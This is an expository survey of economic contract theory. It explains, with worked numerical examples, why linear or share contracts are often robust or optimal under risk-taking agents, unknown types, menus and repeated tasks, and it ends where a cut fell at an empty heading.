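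### An agent who can gamble

A principal who knows the probabilities may still be unable to rely on them, because the agent can change them. A fund manager, for example, can take riskier positions without working any harder. Suppose again that the rewards are 0, 5 and 10. If the agent idles, at no cost, the probabilities of these rewards are 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, and the average is 2. If he works, at a cost of 2, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the average is 6. The cheapest way to make him work is to pay 8 for a reward of 10, which costs the principal 2.4 on average.

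Now suppose the agent sees the reward before he hands it over and can stake a reward of 5 on a fair gamble between 0 and 10. Under the bonus of 8, he always gambles.

| Contract | Profit if he cannot gamble | Profit if he can |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for a reward of 10 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 for a reward of 10 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 3.64 for a reward of 5 or 10 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Share of 1/2 | 3 | 3 |

When the agent can gamble, working raises the chance of a 10 from 0.2 to 0.6, so a bonus of 5 is enough to induce work. The bonus costs the principal 3 on average, the same as giving the agent half the output. The principal can no longer gain by paying mainly for the best result, because the agent can produce that result by gambling.

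Peter Diamond made this argument in the working paper *Managerial Incentives* (Diamond 1995) and published a revised version as Diamond (1998). He supposes that the agent can take any fair gamble and buy any fair insurance, whether or not he works. Under this assumption, no contract that makes him work costs the principal less than paying him a share of the reward. If idling brings in R₀ on average and working brings in R at a cost of c, the share costs her cR/(R − R₀), which is 2 · 6/4 = 3 in the example. A bonus for a reward of 5 would cost 4, because an idle agent could use gambles and insurance to get a reward of 5 four times out of ten.

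Insurance is harder for the agent to get than gambles, because he has to arrange it before he knows the result. If he can only gamble, Diamond must also assume that better results are always stronger evidence of work. In the earlier task, the middle reward was the strongest evidence of work, so the principal paid only for that reward, at an average cost of 1.5. The agent gains nothing by gambling under this contract, since he would only be risking a reward that already earns him the bonus. The contract is also cheaper than a share that makes him work, which costs 3.25 if the three rewards are 0, 5 and 10.

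Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, extend the result to an agent who chooses how hard to work. He sees an intermediate result and can then add any risk that leaves its average unchanged. He gains by gambling wherever his pay is convex in the result, and so receives, on average, the pay of the lowest concave contract (one whose slope never increases) that lies above the original. The principal may as well offer that contract herself.

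Among concave contracts, a linear one is best for the principal when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. Barron and colleagues compare any other concave contract with a linear one that starts from the same payment for the lowest result and leaves the agent equally well off. The linear contract pays less for low results and more for high ones. High results are stronger evidence of effort, so the agent works harder, and the principal gains as long as she keeps part of each extra unit. If the linear contract would pay him more than each extra unit is worth, she does even better with a cheaper linear contract that pays him exactly what it is worth.

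For a risk-neutral principal, other contracts are just as good as the linear one, such as the bonus of 5 in the table. If she dislikes risk even slightly, the linear contract is the only optimal one, because it gives her steadier profits. Barron and colleagues find that it remains optimal even if she likes risk, as shareholders might when they expect a government to rescue their bank. They also find that linear contracts stay optimal when the agent can be asked to report the intermediate result before he can gamble, provided both parties are risk neutral. The same reasoning applies to an agent who can shift results from one date to another.

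### When choices matter more than effort

Diamond has a second argument, which does not need fair gambles. A manager who works hard finds several possible strategies for the firm and picks one. Suppose that if he works, he can choose any probability g within some range for a reward of 5, and a reward of 10 then has probability 0.5 − g². If he does not work, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. If the principal pays him a share of the reward, he maximizes the expected reward by setting g to 0.25, which gives 5.625. If she pays him only for a reward of 10, he sets g to 0 and the expected reward is only 5, but she spends less on making him work.

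The best contract lies between the two and depends on the cost of his effort.

| Cost of effort | Best payment for 5, as a fraction of the payment for 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 |

As the cost of effort shrinks relative to the rewards, the fraction approaches one half and the contract approaches a linear one. Diamond has in mind large firms, where managers' effort might cost millions while their decisions change profits by billions.

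The argument requires that the manager can vary the probabilities in as many ways as the principal can vary the relative payments. If there are four rewards and the manager makes only one choice, several contracts lead him to the best choice. The principal picks the one that induces effort at the lowest expected payment, and it need not be linear. Diamond also applies the argument to pay that depends on how rival firms do. If the manager can trade expected return for a closer match with the rest of the industry, the best contract when the disutility of effort is small does not depend on the rivals' results.

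### Costly risks, risk aversion and losses

If gambling costs the agent something, the principal can make his pay slightly convex. If staking a 5 costs him 1 in the gambling example, she can pay 1.875 for a reward of 5 and 5.75 for a reward of 10. He gains nothing by gambling, and she earns 3.15 instead of 3. Barron and colleagues find the same pattern when the agent's cost rises with the variance he adds. The best contract is convex, but not enough to make him gamble, and it approaches a line as the cost of gambling falls to zero.

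With a risk-averse agent, the condition is that his utility is concave in the result. His pay can still be convex. For example, if pay of w gives him a utility of 2√w, his pay can rise with the square of the result without making him want to gamble. Barron and colleagues show that the best contract makes his utility linear over the range where he would otherwise gamble and concave elsewhere. If he would not gamble at any result, the best contract is the one from Holmström's classic model. In Carroll's model, by contrast, the best contract makes the agent's utility linear throughout, because he might also have unknown actions with less risk.

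Possible losses make it more expensive to give the agent a share of the result, because a linear contract without negative payments must pay at least zero even at the worst result he can reach by gambling. Suppose that effort e brings in e on average and costs the agent e²/2, and that the worst possible result is a loss of L. To get effort e, the principal pays e(x + L) when the result is x, and her average profit is e − e² − eL. With no possible loss, she chooses an effort of 0.5 and earns 0.25. With a possible loss of 0.2, she chooses 0.4 and earns 0.16, and with a possible loss of 1, she chooses zero effort.

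A contract that pays a share of gains and ignores losses is convex, which rewards gambling. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) describes a similar problem in which an agent runs noisy tests to decide which products to launch. He can't be charged for a harmful launch, so a pure share of the value does not stop him from running wasteful tests. The paper studies contracts that combine a bonus for launching with a capped share of the value.

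### Noise that the agent sees first

In other tasks the agent cannot choose the risk, but he learns about it before he decides how hard to work. He might see how his teammates have done, or know of a delay that will hold up a building project. Carroll and Meng study such an agent, whose output is his effort plus a shock. The principal knows only that the shock averages zero and cannot fall below some limit.

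Under a linear contract, another unit of output is worth the same to the agent whatever the shock, so he always makes the same effort. The principal's average profit is then the same for every possible distribution of the shock. Carroll and Meng prove that some contract with this property, which they call reliability, gives the best guarantee. To show that no other contract does better, they find an exponential distribution under which no contract earns more than that guarantee.

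But the best reliable contract is not linear. Suppose effort e costs e²/2 and the shock is never below −0.2. The best linear contract pays 40 percent of output plus a fixed sum of 0.08, and guarantees the principal 0.16. A contract that pays nothing up to an output of 0.2 and 80 percent of everything above it guarantees 0.32. The second contract does better because the agent cannot gamble. If he could, he would add risk around the threshold, and the principal could do no better than the linear contract's 0.16.

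The result also depends on her knowing a lower limit on the shock but not an upper limit. If she knows both, contracts that induce different efforts after different shocks do better. If she knows neither, Carroll and Meng find that no contract guarantees her a positive profit.

### When neither party knows the probabilities

With a new technology, the agent may know little more than the principal. Dumav and Khan (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, assume that both know the list of actions but only a range of possible probabilities for each action's results, and that both judge a contract by its worst case. The agent's range may be narrower than the principal's.

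Suppose again that work costs the agent 2 and brings in 5 on average, and that the chance of a reward of 10 is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The agent's worst case is 0.2, so he works only if the bonus for that reward is at least 10. The principal's worst case is 0.4, because she then pays the bonus more often, and she expects to pay 4 and keep 1. Giving the agent a 0.4 share of the reward instead pays him 2 on average in either case and leaves her 3.

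The bonus is expensive because the principal and the agent fear opposite outcomes. With a linear contract, which gives each a fixed share, both fear only a low average reward. Dumav and Khan show that this makes the linear contract optimal, even if the principal does not know how much better informed the agent is.

### Knowing an average but not the spread

A principal who can calculate an average from past results can usually calculate the spread from the same records. But she might have only totals, like a manufacturer who sees a dealer's yearly sales but not the individual orders. Or she might have good records and doubt that the spread will stay the same. The most convincing reason for doubt is that the agent can change the spread. Diamond studies this case, as do Barron and colleagues.

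She also has to know which action leads to each average, even though she cannot observe the action. She might know this because she has done the job herself or has run a supervised trial. Dütting and colleagues consider this kind of knowledge more natural than the kind Carroll assumes. They compare it to auction models in which the seller knows only the mean and variance of what bidders will pay.

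If the principal knows even a little about the spread of rewards, another contract can be better than the best share. In the three-action example, suppose she also knows that action 2 leads to a reward of 7 at most 52 percent of the time. Paying 3.2 for a reward of 7 then always gets the agent to take action 3 and guarantees the principal about 3.26, more than the 3 she gets from the best share.

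Small errors in the averages do less harm. In the opening example, a share of 0.4 no longer motivates work if work brings in 4.9 on average instead of 5. A share of 0.41 still does as long as the average is at least 4.88, and it costs her only 0.05 more.

An incomplete list of actions is a more serious problem. A share of 0.4 just covers the agent's cost, so the principal's guarantee falls from 3 to zero if the agent may have actions she doesn't know about. If she is unsure of both the list of actions and the spread of results, she should offer the share from Carroll's formula, √(2/5) or about 0.63, which guarantees her only 0.68.

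## When the principal does not know which agent she has

A company that advertises a sales job may know from past hiring that half of all salespeople find the work easy, but not whether a particular applicant does. The applicant's cost or skill is then private information, which economists call his type. The principal knows how often each type occurs, so she can again compare contracts by her average profit instead of by the profit each one guarantees.

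Suppose a project brings in 20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds half the time if the agent works and never if he doesn't, so his work brings in 10 on average. Working costs a low-cost agent 2 and a high-cost agent 5. A share of 0.2 is enough to make the low-cost agent work, but the high-cost agent needs 0.5.

| Low-cost agents | Profit from a share of 0.2 | Profit from a share of 0.5 | Average welfare if both types work |
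|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 5 | 5.75 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 62.5% | 5 | 5 | 6.875 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 5 | 7.4 |

A share of 0.2 gets work only from low-cost agents. A share of 0.5 gets work from everyone but leaves each low-cost agent a rent of 3. The principal therefore offers 0.5 if fewer than 62.5 percent of agents are low-cost, and 0.2 if more are.

In this task, the best share always earns the principal at least half of the average welfare. If half the agents are low-cost, they contribute 4 to the average welfare of 6.5, and the other agents contribute 2.5. A share just large enough to motivate one type earns the principal at least that type's contribution, so the better of the two shares earns at least half the total. With K types, the best share earns at least 1/K of the average welfare.

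The types may differ in skill as well as cost. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, show that when the agent can either work or produce nothing, his choices depend only on the ratio of his cost to his success probability. An agent who succeeds a quarter of the time at a cost of 1 and one who succeeds half the time at a cost of 2 both start working when the payment for success reaches 4, but the second is worth twice as much to the principal.

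### Letting the agent choose his contract

The principal could also offer a menu of contracts and let the agent pick one before he works. The agent knows his type, so his choice can reveal it. In Chu and Sappington's model, the supplier sorts himself by choosing between full reimbursement and cost sharing.

A menu of fixed shares doesn't work, because every type of agent picks the largest share. The principal has to add something to the smaller share to make it attractive. In the example, she could offer a choice between a share of 0.5 and a share of 0.2 plus a fixed sum of 3. A low-cost agent nets 3 from either, but a high-cost agent would take the fixed sum and exert no effort.

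If the principal could see whether the agent worked, a menu of contracts could be very effective. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, give an example with two types. If he works, type A succeeds two thirds of the time at a cost of 1, and type B one third of the time at a cost of 2/3. The principal offers a choice between 3/2 for success and a flat 2/3, and pays either only if the agent works. Type A prefers the bonus, which pays him 1 on average, and type B prefers the flat sum, because the bonus would pay him only 1/2 on average. Each type's expected pay equals his cost. If the principal can't see whether the agent works, both types take the flat sum and don't work.

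### When one contract is best

Gottlieb and Moreira prove that with hidden effort and only two possible outcomes, no menu of contracts earns the principal more than the best single contract, however the agent's types differ and however likely each type is. If every bonus for success in a menu is smaller than the value of success, removing all but the contract with the largest bonus does not lower the principal's profit.

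1. Every agent still accepts, because the remaining contract never takes money from him.
2. Each agent had picked the contract that paid him most for the effort he made. For the same effort, the remaining contract pays him no more.
3. The larger bonus makes him succeed more often, and the principal keeps part of the value of each extra success.

The best single contract pays nothing for failure and a bonus for success. If failure is worth nothing to the principal, this contract pays the agent a fixed share of output, so in the opening example no menu can do better than the best share.

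The first step depends on limited liability. If agents could lose money, some might refuse the remaining contract, and the principal would have to weigh the rents she saves against the agents she loses. The argument also holds only if agents are risk-neutral, since a risk-averse agent may value a smaller bonus as insurance.

For three or more results, Gottlieb and Moreira assume multiplicative separability, which means that extra effort shifts probability between the results in the same proportions for every type and every level of effort. For instance, every type's effort might move probability away from the worst result, with two thirds going to the middle result and one third to the best. Under this assumption, all types agree on which of two contracts gives the stronger incentive, and one contract is again best. The best contract need not be the strongest on the menu, because with several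 results a contract can induce too much effort.

That contract generally pays for one result only, like the best contract for a known agent with two actions, so it is usually not a fixed share. If Innes's conditions on payments and evidence also hold, the best mechanism is a single debt contract, which extends Innes's result to agents with private types. Gottlieb and Moreira show that a single contract typically remains best if the proportions differ slightly between types.

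### When a menu is better

If the types differ in which results their effort makes more likely, a menu can earn more. Suppose a visit to a customer leads to no order, a household order worth 10 or a business order worth 20. An idle salesperson gets these results with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Working costs him 1/2 and shifts a probability of 1/4 from no order to a household order for half of the salespeople, and to a business order for the other half. The probabilities and costs come from the smallest version of Gottlieb and Moreira's example.

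| Offer | Profit from the household type | Profit from the business type | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between 2 per household order and 2 per business order | 9 | 11.5 | 10.25 |
| 2 for either kind of order | 8.5 | 11 | 9.75 |
| Share of 0.2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The menu pays each salesperson only for the kind of order that is evidence of his own work. A single contract has to pay for both kinds of order, so each salesperson is also paid for orders he would have got without effort.

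*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Siwen Liu, 2025) describes a menu that uses a cap to sort agents. The agent can produce any average output a up to 1/2. Producing a costs half of the agents a² and the other half 2a³/3, which is less. If the principal knew the types, she would offer the high-cost agent half of the output and the low-cost agent a third. The low-cost agent would then claim to be the high-cost one.

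She can instead offer a choice between about 46 percent of output, paid only on the first 0.23 units, and 35 percent of all output. The high-cost agent takes the higher rate, because he would not produce more than 0.23 anyway. The low-cost agent is indifferent between the two, takes the lower rate and produces 0.42. This menu earns her 0.198 on average, only two percent more than the 0.194 she earns from the best single share, 39 percent. Liu proves that two commission rates can be worth offering only if at least one of them excludes some outputs.

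### How much a single share can lose

The loss can be far larger when types differ in every respect. In *Bayesian Agency*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021) construct tasks in which each agent can either work or do nothing, and each type produces its own reward. Their task with three types, with the figures multiplied by 64, is as follows.

| Type | Frequency | Reward if he works | Cost | Share he needs |
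|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/21 | 32 | 16 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4/21 | 16 | 12 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 16/21 | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |

The best contract pays 16 for a reward of 32, 12 for 16 and 7 for 8. This pays each agent exactly his cost, and the principal earns 2.29 on average. The best linear contract gives the agent 7/8 of the reward and earns her only 1.33, because she must give the agents who produce 32 the same percentage as those who produce 8. She can do better than the linear contract without offering a menu, since the reward reveals the agent's type. If the pattern continues, the best contract with T types earns at least T/2 times as much as the best linear one.

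However, the rewards in this pattern halve from one type to the next, so with many types the amounts become tiny. Castiglioni and colleagues therefore also measure the loss in money, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1. Their argument tries the shares 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, up to the I-th. At the last of these the principal keeps only a fraction 2⁻ᴵ of the reward, so each agent takes an action whose welfare is within 2⁻ᴵ of the best he can do. Each step between shares adds at most twice as much welfare as the principal earns at the larger one. The best of the I shares therefore earns at least

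(best profit − 2⁻ᴵ) / 2I.

With five shares, the bound is a tenth of the best profit minus 0.3 percent of the largest possible reward. It doesn't depend on the number of types or actions.

A nonlinear contract may be better than a linear one, but it can be hard to compute. With one known agent, the principal solves one linear program per action. With many types, Castiglioni and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to find a contract whose loss ratio grows noticeably more slowly than the number of types, so a fast method would also solve thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. In their construction, each type is a point in a network. A payment that gets one type to work gives the types linked to it an incentive to slack off, so a good contract corresponds to a large set of points with no links between them, which is famously hard to find. The best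 linear contract is easy to compute, because the principal only has to check each type's critical shares. In the worst case, it does about as well as any contract she could compute quickly.

The difficulty remains when agents differ only in cost. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) gives a method that comes within any chosen amount of the best profit, but proves that its running time must grow steeply as that amount shrinks. Castiglioni and colleagues can compute the best contract quickly if there are only a few types or only a few possible results.

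### Bounds for menus and lotteries

Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, compare the best share with the highest possible welfare. With T types and n actions, the best share earns at least 1/(nT) of that welfare, which follows from the earlier bound of n for a single known agent. If the types are equally common and have the same action costs, so that they differ only in their chances of each result, the loss is at most proportional to n log T. For some tasks, the loss reaches n log T up to a constant factor.

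The 2020 paper left open how much a menu can add to the best single contract. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gain can grow in proportion to the number of actions, n, with only three types, and in proportion to the logarithm of the number of types, T, with only two actions besides doing nothing. In the first case, the principal can motivate one type only by paying for a result that another type often produces without effort. With a menu, she can also offer a contract that pays for a different result, which the second type prefers.

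Lotteries can make a menu of shares useful. These lotteries sort the agents, whereas the randomly drawn shares discussed earlier protected the principal against unknown actions. The 2023 paper has an example with two equally common types of agent, given here with larger numbers. One type can bring in 80 at a cost of 72 or do nothing. The other can bring in 10 at no cost or 20 at a cost of 5. With a single share for both types, the principal earns at most 5 on average, which she can do by setting the share at 0, 50 or 90 percent.

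Now suppose the agent can choose between a certain 50 percent share and a lottery that gives him a 90 percent share with probability one-third and nothing otherwise. The second type nets 5 from the certain share and about 4.33 from the lottery, so he takes the certain share. The first type nets zero from either and takes the lottery, which the principal prefers. She earns 10 from the second type and 8/3 from the first, an average of about 6.33.

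Guruganesh and colleagues (2023) prove that this gain, too, can grow in proportion to the number of types if each type has many actions. The best lottery may include shares above 100 percent, on which the principal loses money. But if each type can only choose between working and producing nothing, the best single share earns at least a fixed fraction of what the best menu of lotteries earns.

### Why uncertainty about cost helps a fixed share

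Private types do not always widen the gap between a fixed share and the best contract. In the earlier task, rewards of 1, 10 and 100 cost the agent 0, 8.1 and 97.2, and the best contract earned 2.8 times as much as any share. Suppose each agent's costs are these figures multiplied by a factor drawn uniformly from 1 to 2. An agent with a factor of 1.02 would spend 99.1 to produce 100, which creates less welfare than the free action. Average welfare over all agents is only about 1.05, and no contract can earn the principal more than that. A share of zero earns 1, so the loss ratio falls from 2.8 to at most about 1.05.

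Alon, Dütting, Li and Talgam-Cohen prove a general result of this kind in *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty*. Each action takes a known amount of effort γ, and the agent's type is his cost c per unit of effort. To measure the uncertainty, choose a share α and a fraction q of agents, and let k be the unit cost that the cheapest fraction q do not exceed. Then let η be the fraction of total welfare that comes from agents with a unit cost above k/α. The share α earns the principal at least

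(1 − α) · η · q

of the highest possible welfare. The reasoning is short:

1. With a share α, an agent with a unit cost of αc gets αR − αcγ, or α(R − cγ), from each action. He therefore takes the action that is best for welfare when the unit cost is c. At a half share, for example, an agent with a unit cost of 1 acts like one with a unit cost of 2 who keeps the whole reward.
2. The principal keeps (1 − α)R, which is at least a fraction 1 − α of the costlier agent's welfare.
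3. Each of the cheapest fraction q thus earns her at least 1 − α times the welfare of an agent with unit cost k/α. No agent costlier than that produces more welfare, and together those costlier agents account for a fraction η of the total.

The argument relies on the profit from low-cost agents covering the welfare of high-cost ones. It fails if all agents have the same cost, and there are again tasks on which linear contracts do badly. The argument also requires that agents differ only in cost. In the example from Castiglioni and colleagues, the agent who produces 32 and the one who produces 8 differ in other ways.

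The measure depends on where the welfare comes from as well as on how much the costs vary. Alon and colleagues describe a task in which the unit cost is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 100, but over 99.8 percent of the welfare comes from agents with a cost below 2. The others can do almost nothing worthwhile, so the principal in effect knows which agent she will hire, even though the range of costs is wide.

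Some of the constants are modest. If higher costs are never more common than lower ones, and at least two thirds of the welfare comes from agents more than three times as costly as the cheapest, the principal can earn at least a ninth of the welfare with a linear contract. If costs start at zero, she can earn at least a quarter of the welfare and at least half the profit of the best menu. Alon and colleagues advise against taking these figures literally. They consider it more important that the constants do not grow with the number of actions, n. Without enough uncertainty about the agent, the loss can grow to a factor of n, but in their model it never exceeds n, however many types there are.

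A linear contract is exactly optimal in one case. Suppose work brings in 10 and costs the agent anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability. A share α gets work from a fraction α of agents, so the principal earns 10α(1 − α), which is highest at α = 1/2. No menu of contracts earns more. To hire slightly costlier agents, she has to raise the pay of all the cheaper ones, and when costs are evenly spread, this means that an agent with cost c effectively costs her 2c. A half share makes agents behave as if their costs had doubled, so they work exactly when she wants them to. Alon and colleagues prove that a half share is optimal for any list of actions if costs are spread evenly from zero and the costliest agents are not worth hiring.

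Debt contracts have no such protection. In a small version of their example, three actions cost every type almost nothing, each slightly more than the one before.

| Action | Large reward | Chance of it | Reward otherwise | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 1 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 1 | 3.70 |

Paying the agent 1 percent of the reward is enough to induce action 3 and earns the principal 3.66. Debt contracts favour actions with rare, large rewards, so the agent takes action 3 only if the debt threshold is below about 3.6, and the principal then earns less than 1.8. Her best threshold is about 53, which induces action 2 and earns her 2.03. With n actions of this kind, she never earns more than 3 from debt, while her profit from paying the agent a tiny share grows in proportion to n. These results hold however uncertain she is about the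 agent's cost.

### Several candidates for one task

A principal with several applicants can also make them compete. In the model of Bollini and colleagues, each of N candidates privately knows his cost and his chance of success, and the principal gives the task to at most one of them. In the best mechanism, each candidate reports both, and the principal scores him by the profit he would bring after allowing for his rent. She gives the task to the candidate with the highest score, if that score is positive, and pays him if he succeeds. No candidate gains by misreporting.

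Instead of holding a competition, the principal can choose one candidate and one payment for success in advance, and give him the task if that payment is enough to make him work. With N candidates and K types per candidate, the best such choice earns her at least 1/(NK) of what she would earn if she knew every candidate's type. In the worst case, no mechanism improves on this by more than a constant factor.

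When the principal has several tasks to assign, there may be no best mechanism. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two candidates and two tasks in which the principal can always gain a little by making certain assignments rarer and raising the payment for success in them.

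## Tasks repeated over time

So far the agent has acted once, but a salesperson can watch his orders add up over a month and change his effort as he goes. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied such an agent in 1987. He dislikes risk, his effort affects a running total that also moves at random, and he is paid at the end. The best contract in their model pays a fixed sum plus a share of the final total, regardless of how the total got there.

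### A commission and a sales target

Suppose that in each of three weeks a salesperson sells one unit with probability 3/4 if he works, which costs him 1, and with probability 1/4 if he idles. Working adds 1/2 to his chance of a sale, so he works whenever one more sale is worth at least 2 to him. A commission of 2 per sale therefore makes him work every week. The alternative is a bonus of 4 for selling at least two units in total.

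| Week | Sales so far | Value of one more sale with the commission | Value of one more sale with the bonus | Does he work for the bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | no |

With the bonus, the salesperson idles in the third week if he has already reached the target or can no longer reach it, which happens five times out of eight. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) adds that such a salesperson may push orders into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus. With a commission, the incentive to sell one more unit is the same however much he has sold.

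A steady incentive may not be worth the extra payment. Here the commission brings in 2.25 sales for an average payment of 4.5, and the bonus brings in 1.94 sales for 3.38. The principal prefers the commission only if a sale is worth more than 3.6 to her. So the observation that targets make effort uneven isn't enough to establish Holmstrom and Milgrom's result.

### Why the same terms are best in every period

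The crucial assumption is that the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that his attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much money he already has. His utility from an amount y, after subtracting the cost of his effort, is −e^(−ry), where r measures how much he dislikes risk. If he has already earned w, it becomes

−e^(−r(w + y)) = e^(−rw) · (−e^(−ry)).

His past earnings multiply the utility of every option by the same positive number, so they don't change which option he prefers. In the simplest version of the model, he sells one unit or none in each period and sees all earlier sales before choosing his effort. The argument runs backwards from the end:

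1. In the last period, the agent's past earnings do not affect his choice, and the task is the same after every history. The principal faces the same one-period problem each time, so the same base pay and bonus per sale solve it.
2. In the period before, the future is worth a fixed amount to each party whatever happens now. The principal faces the one-period problem again.
3. Adding up the periods gives a fixed sum plus a constant bonus for each sale. The dates of the sales play no role.

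Holmstrom and Milgrom also let the periods shrink until the agent controls the drift of a Brownian motion, a path that fluctuates randomly at every moment. The agent chooses the same effort throughout, and the final total is normally distributed around that effort.

Letting the agent adjust his effort over time resolves an awkward finding by James Mirrlees. If the agent chooses his effort only once and total output is normally distributed, the principal can get as close as she likes to the efficient result with a flat wage and a severe penalty for extremely low totals. Such totals are overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a diligent agent almost never incurs the penalty. But an agent who can watch the total could slack while it was safely high and work only when it came close to triggering the penalty. Holmström explains that the old model let the principal set a separate payment for every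 possible total while the agent made only one choice, so she could fine-tune the contract to an unrealistic degree.

### How large the share is

Since the best contract is linear, only its two numbers remain to be found. Suppose the final total is the agent's effort e plus noise with variance σ², and effort costs e²/2. The risk in a share α lowers the value of his pay to him by rα²σ²/2. He sets e = α, as in the earlier example of adjustable effort, so the two parties together gain

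α − α²/2 − rσ²α²/2.

The total gain is highest at α = 1/(1 + rσ²), and the fixed sum divides it between the principal and the agent. If the agent's outside option is worth zero, the principal sets the sum so that the agent only just accepts.

| rσ² | Best share | Fixed sum | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

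In the first row the agent is risk-neutral, and the principal sells him the project. In the third row she offers him a half share and no fixed payment. A risk-neutral agent with limited liability gets the same contract, but here she limits the agent's share to reduce the risk he bears rather than his rent.

For other cost functions, Holmström gives the share as 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. An agent whose marginal cost rises more slowly responds more strongly to incentives and gets a larger share.

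### What the result needs

Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, examine the model's assumptions and results. The model requires constant absolute risk aversion and a task that stays the same from period to period. Even under these assumptions, most of the original results establish a form of linearity weaker than paying the agent a share of total output.

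With more than two possible results per period, the best contract is linear in the number of times each result occurs. A contract can be linear in these counts without being linear in the total reward. For example, suppose a contract pays 3 for each reward of 7 and nothing for a reward of 0 or 1. An agent who brings in 1 in each of seven periods earns nothing, while one who brings in 7 once and 0 six times earns 3, although both totals are 7.

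In the continuous-time model, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a contract that pays the agent a share of the total by assuming that the principal sees only the total. Hellwig and Schmidt point out that this argument fails with separate periods, however short, because a principal who sees the total after every period can work out each period's result by subtraction. They recover the contract approximately, for short periods, by assuming that the principal sees only the final total and that the agent can secretly destroy some of the profit.

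Hellwig and Schmidt also find that manipulation by the agent, which Holmstrom and Milgrom stressed, plays no part in most of the analysis. The linearity comes mainly from repeating the same task with an agent whose attitude to risk stays constant. This supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's own doubt about whether their model captured robustness. Carroll started from the same doubt.

Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, let the agent see the noise in each period before he acts, as in Carroll and Meng's model. The contract then has to give him enough incentive whatever the noise turns out to be, instead of only on average. So few contracts do this that the solution stays simple even without the assumption of exponential utility.

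### An agent who cannot lose money

A normally distributed total can be arbitrarily low, so an agent paid a share of it faces unlimited losses. Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon*, keep the continuous-time model but require the final payment to be at least zero. With this requirement, the best contract is no longer a fixed share.

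The agent's promised value, which is what the rest of the contract is worth to him, rises after good results and falls after bad ones. Because he cannot owe money, it cannot drop below zero. If it reaches zero, the principal can no longer lower it after bad results, so she can no longer motivate him. He stops working even if the end date is far off, and Bovo and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability.

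The principal protects herself against this in two ways:

- She starts with weak incentives, so that bad luck cannot wipe out the promised value quickly. For a given promised value, the rate at which pay responds to output rises over time. At the end date it reaches the Holmstrom–Milgrom share, because little time remains for a bad shock to do damage.
- She promises the agent more than his outside option at the outset. Bovo and colleagues call this signing premium a "Golden Hello". It grows with the length of the contract, which bargaining power alone would not explain.

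Before the end date, agents with a higher promised value have stronger incentives because they have more to lose. Pay therefore depends on when good results came as well as on their total. The model includes neither a manager's fading concern for his reputation nor the temptation to inflate short-term results, which economists usually use to explain rising incentives late in a manager's career.

### Learning the share by trial

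In all of these models the principal knows the cost of effort. If she does not, she can learn through repetition, for instance by hiring many workers on a crowdsourcing platform and varying the share she pays them. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, study a principal who deals with a new agent in each of S rounds. She sees the result and knows what it is worth to her, but she does not see the agent's action, cost or type. All rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1.

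Regret measures how well the principal performs while learning which contract to offer. It is the profit she would have made by using the best single contract in every round minus the profit she actually makes. If that contract would earn her 0.25 per round and she earns 220 over 1,000 rounds, her regret is 250 − 220 = 30. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, her average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

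For fixed shares, Zhu and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable regret is of order S^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Their method is simple:

1. Choose a small step ε and consider only the shares 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1.
2. Give each share a score, which is its average profit so far plus an allowance that shrinks as she tries it more often.
3. In each round, offer the share with the highest score. A share she has rarely tried thus gets the benefit of the doubt.

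If the principal uses the first grid point above the best share, she loses at most ε per round, or εS over all rounds. She loses about √(S/ε) more by trying 1/ε different shares. The two losses are equal at ε = S^(−1/3), where each is about S^(2/3). With a million rounds, she tries about a hundred shares and loses about 10,000 from each source, or roughly 0.02 per round in total.

No method can do much better. A saw-tooth profit curve can have many peaks of almost the same height, with one higher by ε because one action costs the agent slightly less than the principal would guess. To find that peak, she has to test about 1/ε shares, and each needs about 1/ε² rounds to distinguish a difference of ε from chance.

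### Contracts with many possible results

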